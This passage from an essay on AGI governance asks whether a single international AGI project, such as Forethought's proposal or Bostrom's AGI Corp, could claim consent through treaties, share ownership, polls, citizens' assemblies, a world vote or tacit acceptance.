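This arrangement fits Articles 34 to 36 fairly well. Outsiders in good standing receive rights on the condition that they don't train large models, and they need not accept those rights in writing. The condition isn't strictly a duty, so a country can break it and take the consequences. For the same reason, a government that accepts its share of the profits has not promised to obey the project. A supporter who counted every country in good standing as consenting to the monopoly would be treating the receipt of rights as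 written acceptance of a duty.

### Who would outvote whom

Votes in the project depend on equity. The United States gets 52%, and the other eight founders get 15% between them. Another 10% is for countries in good standing, half split equally and half split by population. The project sells the remaining 23% in stages to other countries, companies and individuals. Most decisions need a simple majority, but major ones need two thirds. Major decisions include limits on the AI's goals, when to deploy a model or release its weights, which countries are in good standing, how to enforce the rules and whether to amend the treaty.

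The United States decides ordinary matters alone, since everyone else together has at most 48% of the vote. On major matters, if every share carries a vote, it needs almost 15 points more. The other eight founders have 15, which brings the nine to 67%, a third of a point above the threshold. The nine can therefore settle the goals of a superintelligence without any outside votes, but they would have to be nearly unanimous. If the eight hold equal shares, each has just under 1.9%, and any one of them can block a decision unless a country outside the nine votes for it.

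These sums assume that all the equity carries votes, but shares that companies or individuals buy do not, and the note does not make clear whether the 10% for countries in good standing does. Every share without a vote increases the weight of the American ones. The United States would have a two-thirds majority by itself once 22 of the 100 points carried no vote, since it would hold 52 of the remaining 78.

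| Shares that carry votes | Points in total | United States | All nine founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100 | 52% | 67% |
| All except the 10 points for countries in good standing | 90 | 58% | 74% |
| All except the 23 points for sale | 77 | 67.5% | 87% |
| The founders' shares only | 67 | 78% | 100% |

If unsold shares carry no votes, the project could be in the third row on its first day, before it had sold any shares. It could stay there permanently if companies and individuals bought every share on offer. Washington could then change the AI's goals, or the treaty, over the objections of every other member.

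A rule in the note's summary would prevent this by also requiring two thirds of the founding members to agree to major decisions, so the United States would have to persuade five of the other eight. But the draft treaty in the appendix omits this rule and requires only two thirds of the votes. This may be an oversight, but a parliament that ratified the draft as it stands would be accepting the version in which one country might decide everything.

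Forethought adds physical checks. Leaders of all the founding states would have switches that could shut down the data centers, half of which would be on American soil. If the engineering allows, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could use them. These checks would protect the other eight founders from the United States but do nothing for other countries. If every outside country were in good standing, India, with nearly 1.5 billion people, would have a reserved share of about 1%. New Zealand would have nearly twice as much for 5 million people, through an equal share of the founders' 15%.

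Forethought calls the group of founders unrepresentative and "unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control. It ranks such a project as more legitimate than one run by the United States alone and less legitimate than one led by the United Nations. That ranking seems fair, but being more legitimate than a purely American project doesn't mean that anyone outside the nine has consented.

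### How Intelsat was founded

The original Intelsat began in much the same way, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). In 1962 Congress created a company, COMSAT, to set up a global satellite system with other nations. Within a month the US government decided to keep the United Nations and the developing countries out of the negotiations. It feared the Soviet Union would stall any talks at the UN. It also wanted votes to depend on how much each country used the system, and it expected developing countries to insist on one vote per nation. It assumed they would accept its terms later.

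In August 1964 the United States, a group of European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements. Officials estimated each country's use from its international telephone traffic, including long domestic calls, which helped the United States because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes and was guaranteed at least 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision required its votes plus another 12.5 points. For some of these, including the budget and launches, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 points, so the Europeans alone could delay such a decision but not block it. In practice the members made most of their decisions unanimously.

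The Europeans had considered threatening to build a rival system. They realized they didn't have the technology and settled for the best terms they could get, including a promise to renegotiate later. Poorer countries joined an organization whose rules others had already written.

Intelsat worked, and many countries were glad of it, but it is limited evidence about consent to an AGI project because countries had real power to refuse it. The Americans couldn't run a global satellite network without some help from the countries it served. They needed radio frequencies, which an international body allocated by one vote per nation, and ground stations on foreign soil. A government that didn't want the service could refuse to have a station built. Intelsat also couldn't stop outsiders from launching satellites, and in 1971 the Soviet Union set up its own system, Intersputnik. By contrast, a country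 that turned down the AGI project might still feel the effects of everything the project did.

### From the voter to the treaty

If all nine founders ratify, one can trace whose agreement this represents from the treaty back to the voters. The figures below are rounded estimates based on population statistics and each country's latest national election results as of early 2026. The last row shows votes for the winning presidential candidate in the United States and South Korea, and for the parties in government elsewhere.

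| | People | Share of the world |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 8.3 billion | 100% |
| People in the nine founding states | 765 million | 9% |
| Adults among them | 615 million | 7% |
| Those who voted | 375 million | 4.5% |
| Those who voted for the president or parties in office | 170 million | 2% |

So about one person in fifty would have voted for the governments that signed. Even those people voted about prices, immigration, the health service or the other candidate's character, not about an international AGI project. Marta, the fisheries inspector in Chile, appears only in the first row. Unless Chile joins, none of her votes has any connection with the treaty.

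If every party in all nine parliaments supported ratification, one could argue for counting everyone who voted, not just those who voted for the winners. That gives 4.5%. One could also argue that people who did not vote left the choice to those who did, and that parents may decide for their children. These arguments are respectable, and together they would bring the figure up to 9%. But the last few steps rest on the authority of democratic institutions over people who did not choose the government. No argument of this kind applies across a border, because Americans and Germans have no standing to appoint a representative for Marta.

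The chain is also weak within the nine. Locke held that a legislature may not transfer the power to make laws to anyone else, because the people delegated it to that legislature alone. Modern parliaments routinely hand over powers, and an absolute rule against it would make the European Union impossible. Still, some courts recognize a limit. In its 2009 judgment on the EU's Lisbon Treaty, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that German institutions may not give the Union the power to decide on its own powers. It also held that Germany could not join a European federal state without a direct decision by the German people. If an AGI project could turn into a government, an ordinary vote in the Bundestag might not be enough for Germany to join it, even under German law.

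### If nearly every state ratified

A supporter could seek ratification by almost every country, as with the UN Charter, rather than by a small club. That would answer the objection about borders, since Chile would then be a party. It would also bring in many governments that their people cannot remove.

The V-Dem Institute, which rates the world's political systems every year, estimated in its 2025 report that 72% of the world's people lived under autocracy, which leaves about 2.3 billion in democracies. If about 1.7 billion of them are adults, two thirds of those adults vote and half of the voters choose the government, then about 570 million people, or 7% of the world, voted for a democratic government that ratified. That is more than three times the figure for the nine founders, but still a small minority.

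The calculation depends on how one classifies India. V-Dem counts it as an electoral autocracy, a system with multiparty elections that fall short of democratic standards, though many people would dispute that. If India counted as a democracy, the share of people under autocracy would fall to about 54%, and the votes for India's governing coalition would bring the total to about 10% of humanity. People in other electoral autocracies vote too, and some of them sincerely support their rulers. Some people under autocracy may therefore agree with what their government signs, but we can't tell from the signature whether they do.

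### Whether states have consent to give

The philosopher Allen Buchanan (2004) argues in *The Legitimacy of the International Legal System* that state consent cannot make the international legal order legitimate, although most international lawyers think it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) summarizes his two reasons. State consent isn't enough, because states are often the worst violators of human rights. It also isn't necessary, because states have many obligations under international law that they never agreed to, and these can be legitimate if they meet a minimal standard of justice.

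Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, develop the argument about bodies such as the World Trade Organization. They define legitimacy as a right to rule, which gives the people under the rules some moral reason to comply or at least not to interfere. They argue that a government that abuses its people and answers to nobody lacks this right, so it cannot pass legitimacy on by ratifying a treaty.

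Defenders of state consent reply that requiring it protects weak countries, because powerful ones could otherwise impose rules written to suit themselves. Besson, a professor of international law, defends the consent of democratic states, provided it is free, fair and informed. Pavel reports that she values it as a way for small countries to resist domination by large ones. Buchanan and Keohane answer that requiring every state's consent would give each tyranny a veto. They add that weak states usually have more to fear from powerful ones acting outside international institutions than inside them.

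That last point is plausible for the WTO but much less so for an AGI project. The WTO gives Ecuador a court where it can sue the United States. The Forethought project would give the United States 52% of the votes in an organization that might control the most powerful technology ever built, so a weak state might have most to fear from what powerful states did through that organization.

Restricting the test to democracies helps only in part. Buchanan and Keohane observe that even within one country, officials make countless decisions that no voter ever considered, and an international body adds more links to the chain. At some point, voters have so little effect on what happens that they are in control only in name. Democratic governments also answer to their own citizens, who tend to be richer than the people elsewhere who will live with the results. Buchanan and Keohane would still presume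 that a global institution is illegitimate unless rights-respecting democracies continue to consent to it, perhaps by periodically reaffirming the treaty. For them, the agreement of the nine founders would be something like an entrance requirement for the project, which they would then judge by whether it respects basic rights, does better than the alternatives and keeps to its stated aims.

### When a state may refuse

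Thomas Christiano, a philosopher at the University of Arizona, defends state consent while accepting most of these criticisms. In *Replies to David Alvarez, David Lefkowitz, and Michael Blake* (2016), he hopes that the world will one day have more centralized democratic institutions, but thinks that trying to build a global state within the next couple of hundred years would be self-defeating. In his view, states are currently best able to hold power accountable to ordinary people, and international bodies that could overrule them might damage the only democratic institutions that work. He also thinks that nobody knows the best way to end poverty or keep the peace, so the world gains when countries are free to try different methods.

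States therefore have what he calls a qualified immunity, meaning that others may not impose obligations on a state that has refused an agreement in good faith. But some aims are morally mandatory, including peace and avoiding global environmental disaster, and a state that rejects one plan for achieving them has to propose another that could work. A state loses its immunity if it refuses because it wants a free ride or because it rejects what some 97% of well-informed scientists believe. It also loses immunity if refusing would prevent the common aim from being achieved, as when some drivers adopt their own rules of the road. Other states may then pressure it, and perhaps even coerce it, in proportion to what is at stake.

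Preventing an AI catastrophe looks like the kind of aim Christiano has in mind. Suppose Brazil won't join the monopoly because its scientists believe that several regulated laboratories would be safer, and it offers to help inspect them. On his account, Brazil is within its rights, but a country that refuses because it hopes to attract companies fleeing the ban is not.

Informed people disagree about whether only a monopoly could prevent disaster, and the immunity protects this kind of disagreement. If it were clear that only a monopoly could, supporters would have a strong argument that the rules of the road apply to Brazil too, since a second AGI project could defeat the purpose of having only one. Christiano also leaves it to the community of states to judge whether a refusal is unreasonable, and nine founders with a financial interest in the answer would be poor judges.

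Christiano also requires the negotiation to be fair, as well as free of coercion and deception, and fairness would be hard for the project to achieve. Ideally, states would have equal bargaining power, or power in proportion to their populations and to how much they have at stake. The United States has about 4% of the world's people but would have 52% of the votes. Christiano concedes that negotiations can't be fully fair while wealth is so unequal. He suggests open conferences with many countries present, where rich states dislike being seen to bully poor ones, and coalitions of poorer states that bargain together, as workers do in a trade union. Forethought recommends starting with a small group because it is faster. That could be a good reason if AGI is only a few years away, but everyone else would have less say over the terms.

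The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's principle of salience offers another ground for binding states that refuse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the principle holds that when many states with a large combined population have agreed on a common practice, others have at least a provisional duty to join, provided that this would make the international order more legitimate. Ratification by nine states with 9% of the world's people would be a weak basis for such a duty, though near-universal ratification would be a much better one. But Dworkin's principle and Christiano's exceptions both explain why a state might have a duty despite refusing, so a supporter who relies on them is no longer claiming that everyone consented.

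### Signing for fear of being left out

In March 1939 Emil Hácha, the president of Czechoslovakia, went to Berlin, where Hermann Göring threatened to bomb Prague. Hácha signed his country over to German protection before morning. The Vienna Convention deals with such cases in two articles. Article 51 denies legal effect to a state's consent obtained by threats or acts against its representative. Article 52 voids a treaty procured by the threat or use of force in violation of the UN Charter's principles.

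Neither article covers economic pressure. When states negotiated the convention, a group of mostly developing countries wanted Article 52 to include it. Other states objected that this would put many treaties in doubt. The conference left the article as it was and condemned economic coercion in a separate declaration. A government's consent is therefore legally valid even if it signs because it fears the economic consequences of being left out.

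Forethought's account of how the project might come about includes several kinds of pressure, some of it on the United States. Countries in the chip supply chain could threaten to withhold machines or sell them to China, and some governments might threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centers or war if the United States went ahead alone. Forethought lists these as possibilities in a crisis, not as advice. But if a threat of force did lead the United States to join, the treaty might be void under Article 52, and the project would lose the ratification it needed most.

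Other countries would join for fear of what happens if they don't. Forethought observes that if the United States built AGI alone, they would have comparatively little control over it and little share in its benefits, and at worst they could lose all power over their future. A government that believed this would agree to almost any terms. Buchanan and Keohane argue similarly that staying out of the WTO would harm a weak democracy so much that its membership is "hardly voluntary", and consent has to be substantially voluntary before it can justify anything.

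One may object that this standard is too strict. People accept jobs because they need money, and a poor country that joins a profitable organization is usually better off for it. An offer can be too good to refuse without being coercive. Whether it is coercive depends on what the country would have had otherwise. If the project shares medicines that would never have existed without it, a country that joins to get them has accepted an offer. If the members cut off the supply of chips that the country could have bought freely before the project existed, that is closer to a threat.

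The Forethought plan contains some of each. A country can decline to become a member and still keep most of the benefits, so membership is a fairly free choice. Declining the ban is harder, because members would then shut the country out of AI-related trade, which could be most trade if AI comes to run most of the economy. Supporters will say that the fair comparison is with an American monopoly, under which the country would have had even less. This may be true, but the United States would then be both helping to make the offer and the reason the alternative was so bad, much like Hyams's man with the rope.

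Governments would not all be under the same pressure to ratify. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and could hold out for better terms because the project would need those machines. Kenya has nothing comparable to withhold. Its government might read the treaty just as carefully and sign it for good reasons, but the other members would have little to lose if it refused.

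## Asking individuals: shares, surveys, assemblies and a world vote

Chile could ratify the treaty without asking Marta. A supporter who wanted her own agreement could bypass governments and sell her a share in the project, poll her, seat her in an assembly that studies it, or let her vote on it. She would be doing something different in each case, and it matters whether her answer could commit anyone else.

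### Buying a share

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) sets out a plan in which companies build AGI under a government's rules and sell shares to investors all over the world. There could be one such company or several, and he does not say which would be better. Only the version with one company, which he calls AGI Corp, would be a single AGI project. In that version, the United States could refuse to license anyone else, let AGI Corp buy up its competitors and press other countries to ban competitors there. Foreign governments and their citizens, including those of America's rivals, could buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country.

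Some shares would carry far more votes than others. In Bostrom's illustration, a class A share has one vote, a class B share ten and a class C share a thousand. Anyone might be able to buy class A shares. Classes B and C might be only for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, with some class C shares going to founders. If 1% of the shares were class C and the rest class A, class C owners would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom says that voting rights should ideally be widely spread, and that he uses these numbers only to show how one could separate votes from profits.

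Bostrom argues that such a company could represent the world better than a government project would. If the United States nationalized AGI, 95.8% of the world's people would have no stake in it. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to almost 1, when one person has everything. A national project in which all Americans had equal stakes would score 0.96. He puts global share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly more equal.

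But this comparison depends on the alternative he chose. When one group shares everything equally and everyone else gets nothing, the coefficient is 1 minus the group's share of the population. A consortium of countries with 9% of the world's people, like Forethought's nine founders, would therefore score 0.91 on the same assumptions, about the same as the stock market. One vote per person would score 0. The figure for shares also omits the extra votes of classes B and C.

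Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence, though he doubts that a realistic alternative would give them more. He suggests that governments or charities could buy shares for them. He also concedes that a collaboration between governments might seem more legitimate to some countries than a foreign corporation. He makes these points without claiming that the world has consented, and he says in a preamble to the paper that he offers the model for comparison and does not have a very high level of conviction in it.

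Someone else might make that claim and point to shareholders in a hundred countries. Those shareholders would actually have consented to the company's charter, including the rule that other shareholders may outvote them, and they could usually sell if they disliked the result. But owning shares in an airline does not oblige anyone to live where the airline tells her to. An investor in AGI Corp might even want a law against AGI and hold shares as a hedge in case none passes, or she might have bought her share to vote against the management.

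Bostrom also counts people who would take part indirectly, through pension and index funds. Most employees in Chile have to save for retirement through private funds that invest partly abroad, so Marta could own a small stake in AGI Corp without having heard of it. Buying shares binds at most the person who chose to buy them, but the ban on rival projects would also apply to everyone else.

### Answering a pollster

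Pollsters can reach people who have no money to invest. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to superintelligence, published a poll of 2,000 American adults interviewed from 29 September to 5 October 2025. The pollster's report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), gives a margin of error of 2.2 points. Respondents read that "superhuman AI" would significantly exceed the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks, that supporters expect enormous benefits, and that critics warn of extreme risks. They then said how, if at all, it should be developed.

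The answers were mostly unfavorable. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% would allow it only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. Bryson Gillette classed 16% as "bought in", meaning they would leave development to normal business or have it happen as quickly as possible, and another 16% as ambiguous. For "expert-level" AI, which is closer to AGI, the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 17% said never and 40% said not until it is proven safe and controllable. When asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, respondents put international scientific organizations first, national regulators a close second and the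 companies developing it fourth.

The institute's leaders claimed more than the poll supports. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the press release, quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. His 95% includes everyone who didn't choose "as quickly as possible", even people who were content with normal business and people whose answers were ambiguous. Anthony Aguirre, the executive director, said that the institute had asked humanity and that humanity found the companies' conduct unacceptable, but the institute had asked only a sample of Americans, who are about 4% of humanity.

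A newer poll covers more countries. Public First interviewed over 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, a Ukrainian news report. Respondents chose between pausing AI development because AI is already good enough and continuing it for significant benefits. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in the United Kingdom, with Canada, France, Spain and the United States in between. Between 31% and 40% in each country wanted to continue. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that in several of these countries, most people would accept their own country falling behind if that made AI safer. All six countries are rich, and together they contain about 8% of the world's people.

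Results also depend on the options offered. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) had American voters choose between policies, each paired with the strongest objection to it, and they preferred required safeguards to both a ban and no regulation. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. Chalfant's *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (2026) reports that when Gallup asked about AI in general, more adults had positive feelings than negative ones in 34 of 37 countries. These findings can all be true, since a person can like a translation app and still dread superintelligence, but a campaigner for almost any policy could cite one of them as support.

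Even a good poll records opinions, not consent. About 90% of American adults tell pollsters that they support organ donation, but only about 60% have registered as donors. A hospital that removed a dead man's kidneys because 90% of adults support donation would be acting without his consent. Registering changes what surgeons may do, whereas a survey respondent knows that her answer gives nobody permission to do anything. She may never have thought about superintelligence before being asked, and she breaks no promise if she says the opposite next week. Even if her answer did count as consent, it would not cover the other 270 million or so American adults.

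Polls can still count against a claim of consent. People sometimes consent to things they dislike, as most surgical patients do, but a supporter who says that the public has already accepted superintelligence must explain why most Americans in the sample said no, or not yet. He can't easily put it down to ignorance. Among respondents who knew most about what current AI can do, 72% were "not bought in" to superhuman AI, compared with 49% of those who knew least. (This doesn't prove that learning more would make anyone more cautious.)

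Supporters of an international project could take some encouragement from the same poll. A third of respondents would allow superhuman AI once it was safe, and international scientists were the public's first choice to make the decision. But trusting scientists to decide whether to build superintelligence doesn't imply wanting them to own it, or wanting everyone else to be forbidden to build it. Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* describes a 2024 survey in which majorities in all 11 countries wanted an independent authority to oversee generative AI. That isn't support for a single project either, because a regulator doesn't usually act as the only developer of the technology it oversees.

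*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) cites another study in which over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. That finding doesn't show what they would think of governments building it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of public preferences, surveyed people on whether their own country should work with others on global problems "even if this reduces [country]'s national sovereignty". That question is more relevant to the project, but someone could say yes while thinking of a problem like fisheries. A useful poll would need separate questions about the risk, the ban, the choice of goals and obedience, because Marta would answer them differently.

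### The demand for public buy-in

Alongside its poll, the Future of Life Institute launched a petition, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Fortune (2025) reported on 22 October 2025 that more than 1,000 people had signed, including Trump ally Steve Bannon and Mike Mullen, formerly America's most senior military officer. The list later grew to more than 71,000 names, still a tiny fraction of the world's people.

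The petition makes no exception for government projects, so the prohibition would apply to a single AGI project as soon as it tried to develop superintelligence. But the petition does not say what buy-in is, whose is required or how to measure it. The press release says that companies lack "broad public consent". Des Browne, a former British defense secretary who signed the petition, describes the condition as "widespread public consent" in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary published by the London defense institute RUSI. The public could buy in merely by becoming more favorable to the idea in polls, which would fall well short of consent.

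The signatories also describe the first half of the demand in different ways. Browne wants Britain to prohibit superintelligence at home and then build a coalition to prohibit it everywhere. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says in the press release that the proposal is not a ban in the usual sense, only a requirement for adequate safety measures. If two experts can read one sentence so differently, a ballot paper on the whole project would be hard to draft.

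The demand that nobody go ahead without strong public support is reasonable. But strong support for a project wouldn't mean that the people who still objected had agreed to it.

### Choosing people by lot

Most people are unprepared when they answer a poll. A citizens' assembly, whose members are drawn by lot, is meant to solve that problem by giving them time to question experts and argue with one another before they reach a view.

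Such exercises have already been held on AI. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people online from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. They recruited a group in each country to resemble its population, gave participants briefing materials, put them in small discussion groups and surveyed them before and after. The participants considered how chatbots should give advice and how human they should seem. Meta chose the subject and was free to ignore the results.

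Lazar and Pascal (2023), in *AGI and Democracy*, distinguish democratic inputs of this kind from democratic control, because whoever accepts the inputs still sets the agenda. They want the public to decide whether to build AGI at all, a question the Meta forum never discussed. If the public said yes, they would want a well-funded public developer to work alongside private companies, so their view gives little support to a monopoly.

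A supporter could put Lazar and Pascal's question to an assembly drawn from the whole world. The Global Assembly of 2021, which discussed the climate crisis, shows how one might choose the members. The organizers had a computer pick 100 points on the globe, with crowded areas more likely to be chosen. Local groups near each point found several candidates, and a second lottery chose one for each place so that the 100 members would roughly match the world in age, sex, education and other respects. Each member of an assembly that size would represent 83 million people, so Chile, with about 20 million, would probably have no member.

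Giving everyone an equal chance of a seat in an assembly has some appeal. People chosen by lot don't have to please donors or win reelection, and courts already trust juries with decisions about life and liberty. But suppose a hospital drew 100 patients by lot, carefully explained a new operation to them, and 95 agreed to have it. The hospital would have learned that most of its patients would probably agree if they understood the operation. It still could not operate on the patients it hadn't asked, let alone on the five who refused.

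The comparison is unfair in one respect, because a surgeon can treat patients one at a time, but nobody can build AGI for only some people. Someone has to decide for everyone, and a well-informed assembly might decide better than a parliament or a board. That would be a reason to give it the decision, but its members still wouldn't be Marta's agents, because she didn't appoint them and can't dismiss them.

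Ireland gave its assembly a more modest job. It helped voters make up their minds, but they still made the decision in a referendum. The assembly's 99 citizens, whom a polling company had recruited to reflect the population, recommended in 2017 that the country change its near-total constitutional ban on abortion. Parliament then called the referendum, and in May 2018 about 66% of voters agreed to remove the ban.

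### A vote of the whole world

The project's founders could likewise put the question to a world vote, but this would be an enormous undertaking. About 640 million people voted over six weeks in India's 2024 general election, the largest in history, and a world vote might need to collect five times as many votes.

Suppose a world of 8 billion people holds a vote. About 30% are under 18, which leaves 5.6 billion adults, all of whom may vote. Turnout is 60%, which would be respectable for a national election, and 60% of the voters say yes.

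| | People | Share of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Voted yes | 2.02 billion | 25% |
| Voted no | 1.34 billion | 17% |
| Could have voted but did not | 2.24 billion | 28% |
| Too young to vote | 2.40 billion | 30% |

The project has won by 20 points, and one in four of the world's people voted for it. That is far more support than ratification could offer. About 170 million people voted for the governments of Forethought's nine founders, mostly with other matters in mind, whereas 2 billion have voted for the project itself. If the ballot explained the terms properly and people could refuse without fear, these 2 billion would have given express consent, but the other 6 billion would not.

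Higher turnout would help, though perhaps less than one might expect. If every adult voted and 60% still said yes, the yes voters would be 42% of humanity. A majority of humanity would require yes votes from more than 71% of all adults. Some people would count children with their parents. If children were split in the same proportions as adults, this would raise the original result from 25% to 36%.

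Some governments might also refuse to hold the vote. China has about a fifth of the world's adults. If its citizens could not take part and everyone else voted as before, yes votes would fall to 1.6 billion, or 20% of humanity, and the number of people without a vote would rise to 3.5 billion, or 44%. A supporter might count the 2.24 billion who could vote but did not as content with either result, but would have to argue that this is what their silence meant.

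### Why the losers should accept the result

No such argument is available for the 1.34 billion who voted no, because they were asked and refused. A supporter can say at most that by taking part they agreed to abide by the result, as two people do when they toss a coin for the last slice of cake. But either person can decline to toss the coin. If the vote will go ahead and its result will apply to a woman whether or not she takes part, she may be voting no to defend herself with the only means she has. The American anarchist Lysander Spooner made this point about elections in 1870.

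Locke thought that the majority could bind a political community only because each member had first agreed to join it and to accept the majority's decisions. Rousseau also wrote that majority voting presupposes unanimity on at least one occasion. AGI Corp's shareholders would meet this requirement by buying shares knowing that others could outvote them, but the world's population has never agreed to form one electorate.

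Many defenders of democracy think a vote binds the losers because each person is entitled to an equal say, not because they consented. People who share a world have to settle some matters together, even though they will go on disagreeing about them. Whether to have an AGI monopoly is one of these matters, since Marta can't live with one while her neighbor lives without it. Giving each of them one vote treats their judgments as equally important, and losers who defy the result put their own judgment above everyone else's. Christiano, who defends state consent in international law, is also one of the best-known defenders of this view of democracy.

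A theorem gives the view some support. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that, with two options, simple majority rule is the only method that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets any one voter break a tie. Requiring two thirds would favor the status quo, which may seem wise when a decision is irreversible. Under that rule the project in the example, with 60% of the vote, would have lost, and the race between companies would have continued, with its own risks, because 40% of voters preferred it.

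The democratic reply is strong, and it suits a world vote much better than a treaty among nine countries, because Marta's vote would count as much as a Californian's. It doesn't rest on the losers' consent, but it may give them a better reason to accept the result.

Whether it is good enough depends on how equal a say people have. Whoever writes the question has more influence than anyone who answers it, especially if the ballot combines the ban with obedience. A world majority can also override whole regions: the project could still get its 60% if every voter in Africa voted no. Defenders of majority rule have long worried about groups that lose every time, and people whose region had rejected the project might reasonably ask why they belonged in the same electorate as those who imposed it.

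People who lose a national election usually accept the result, partly because they can campaign, persuade others and win five years later. If the project turned into the world government that Forethought describes, later votes would take place only if its board allowed them. The majority would then have used its equal say to deprive everyone else of theirs, including the 2.4 billion people who had been too young to vote.

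## Tacit acceptance by populations

In the imagined world vote, 2.24 billion eligible adults did not vote. A supporter might say that they still agree to the project because they use AI every day, benefit from it, haven't protested, and continue to live in countries that joined. People make the same kind of argument for ordinary governments, which most citizens have never expressly accepted. Philosophers have disputed that argument for more than three hundred years.

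### Locke's traveler and Hume's peasant

In his *Second Treatise of Government*, John Locke argues that a man can consent to obey a government's laws without saying so, in effect just by being in its territory. He holds that anyone who owns or enjoys any part of that territory gives this tacit consent, whether he inherits an estate, rents a room for a week or only travels on the highway.

Locke also thinks the duty to obey lasts only as long as the enjoyment. A landowner who has only tacitly consented may sell his land and join another commonwealth, or help to found a new one wherever land is "free and unpossessed". Living quietly under a country's laws doesn't make him a member of it, just as a long-staying guest doesn't join the family by having to follow the rules of the house. To become a member he has to make an express promise, which Locke thinks normally binds him for life.

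On Locke's account, an AGI project could expect obedience from people on its own territory, which for years might be just some offices and data centers. To apply his argument to Marta, a supporter would have to show that she enjoys something that belongs to the project, or that her government's membership has made Chile the project's territory.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), replied that staying in a country can imply consent only if a person believes he has a choice. Most people think they owe allegiance by birth, so it would be absurd to treat their staying as a choice. Many also could not leave, such as Hume's poor peasant, who knows no foreign language or customs and lives from day to day on small wages. Hume thought that inferring the peasant's consent was like saying that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's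 rule by staying on board, though he could leave only by jumping into the ocean and drowning.

Hume thought the truest case of tacit consent was a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws. A modern equivalent would be an engineer who read the project's charter and then moved to its headquarters to work there, but few people would be in her position.

### When silence counts

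Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, illustrates tacit consent with a board meeting. The chairman announces that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday at eight instead of the usual Thursday, and asks whether anyone objects. Nobody speaks. The directors have consented to the change as truly as if they had said "aye", and they are now obliged to attend on Tuesday. Simmons sets five conditions for silence to count as consent.

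1. The situation clearly calls for consent, and the person knows this.
2. The person has a definite and reasonably long period in which to object, and knows how to do it.
3. The person knows when that period ends.
4. The accepted way of objecting is reasonable and reasonably easy.
5. Objecting does not have extremely harmful consequences for the person.

A board that let directors object only by doing a perfect back handspring would break the fourth condition. A chairman who was also the local magistrate and jailed everyone who objected would break the fifth. But a director who keeps quiet because he is nervous or hopes for a lift to the station has still consented.

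A whole country's silence can come close to meeting these conditions. In 2010 Chile made every adult an organ donor unless he or she objected. People could refuse when they renewed their identity cards, and millions did. In 2013 the law changed to require a notarized declaration from anyone who wanted to refuse. Marta's silence would have been fairly good evidence of her wishes under the first rule and weaker evidence under the second.

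### Using AI products

In an essay for Vox, Sigal Samuel (2024) questions whether the public consents to what AI companies are doing. Some people conclude that it does because ChatGPT had 100 million active users two months after its launch. Samuel argues that many users don't know the systems' true downsides, including how much energy they consume. Many also feel pressed to use technology they would rather avoid, as she does with X, which she joined because it seems to be expected in her profession.

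These two reasons may not be enough. As Hyams argued, people can consent without full information, and a journalist's reluctance to leave X looks more like the director's hope of a lift than the threat of jail. Samuel's other reason is stronger. Even if using a product counts as consent to something, it doesn't count as consent to building AGI. Someone may like a tool that translates or predicts the shape of a protein and still not want anyone to build a machine that surpasses people at general reasoning.

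A supporter could answer that the distinction has blurred, since companies now sell general models that they hope to develop into AGI, and subscribers help pay for the work. But a driver who buys gasoline helps pay for new oil wells without agreeing to have one on her land. Using today's products is also weak evidence of support for a monopoly, because they come from rival companies. A programmer who switches to a chatbot that writes better code is taking advantage of the competition that a single project would end.

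Suppose Marta asks a chatbot to translate a Norwegian engine manual. She doesn't know that anyone would treat this as her answer to a question about AGI, so Simmons's first condition fails. Nobody has given her a period in which to object or told her when it closes, so the second and third fail too. Refusing would be easy and cause her little inconvenience, since she could use a dictionary instead. But people have many reasons for not using a chatbot, so nobody would see her choice as a protest.

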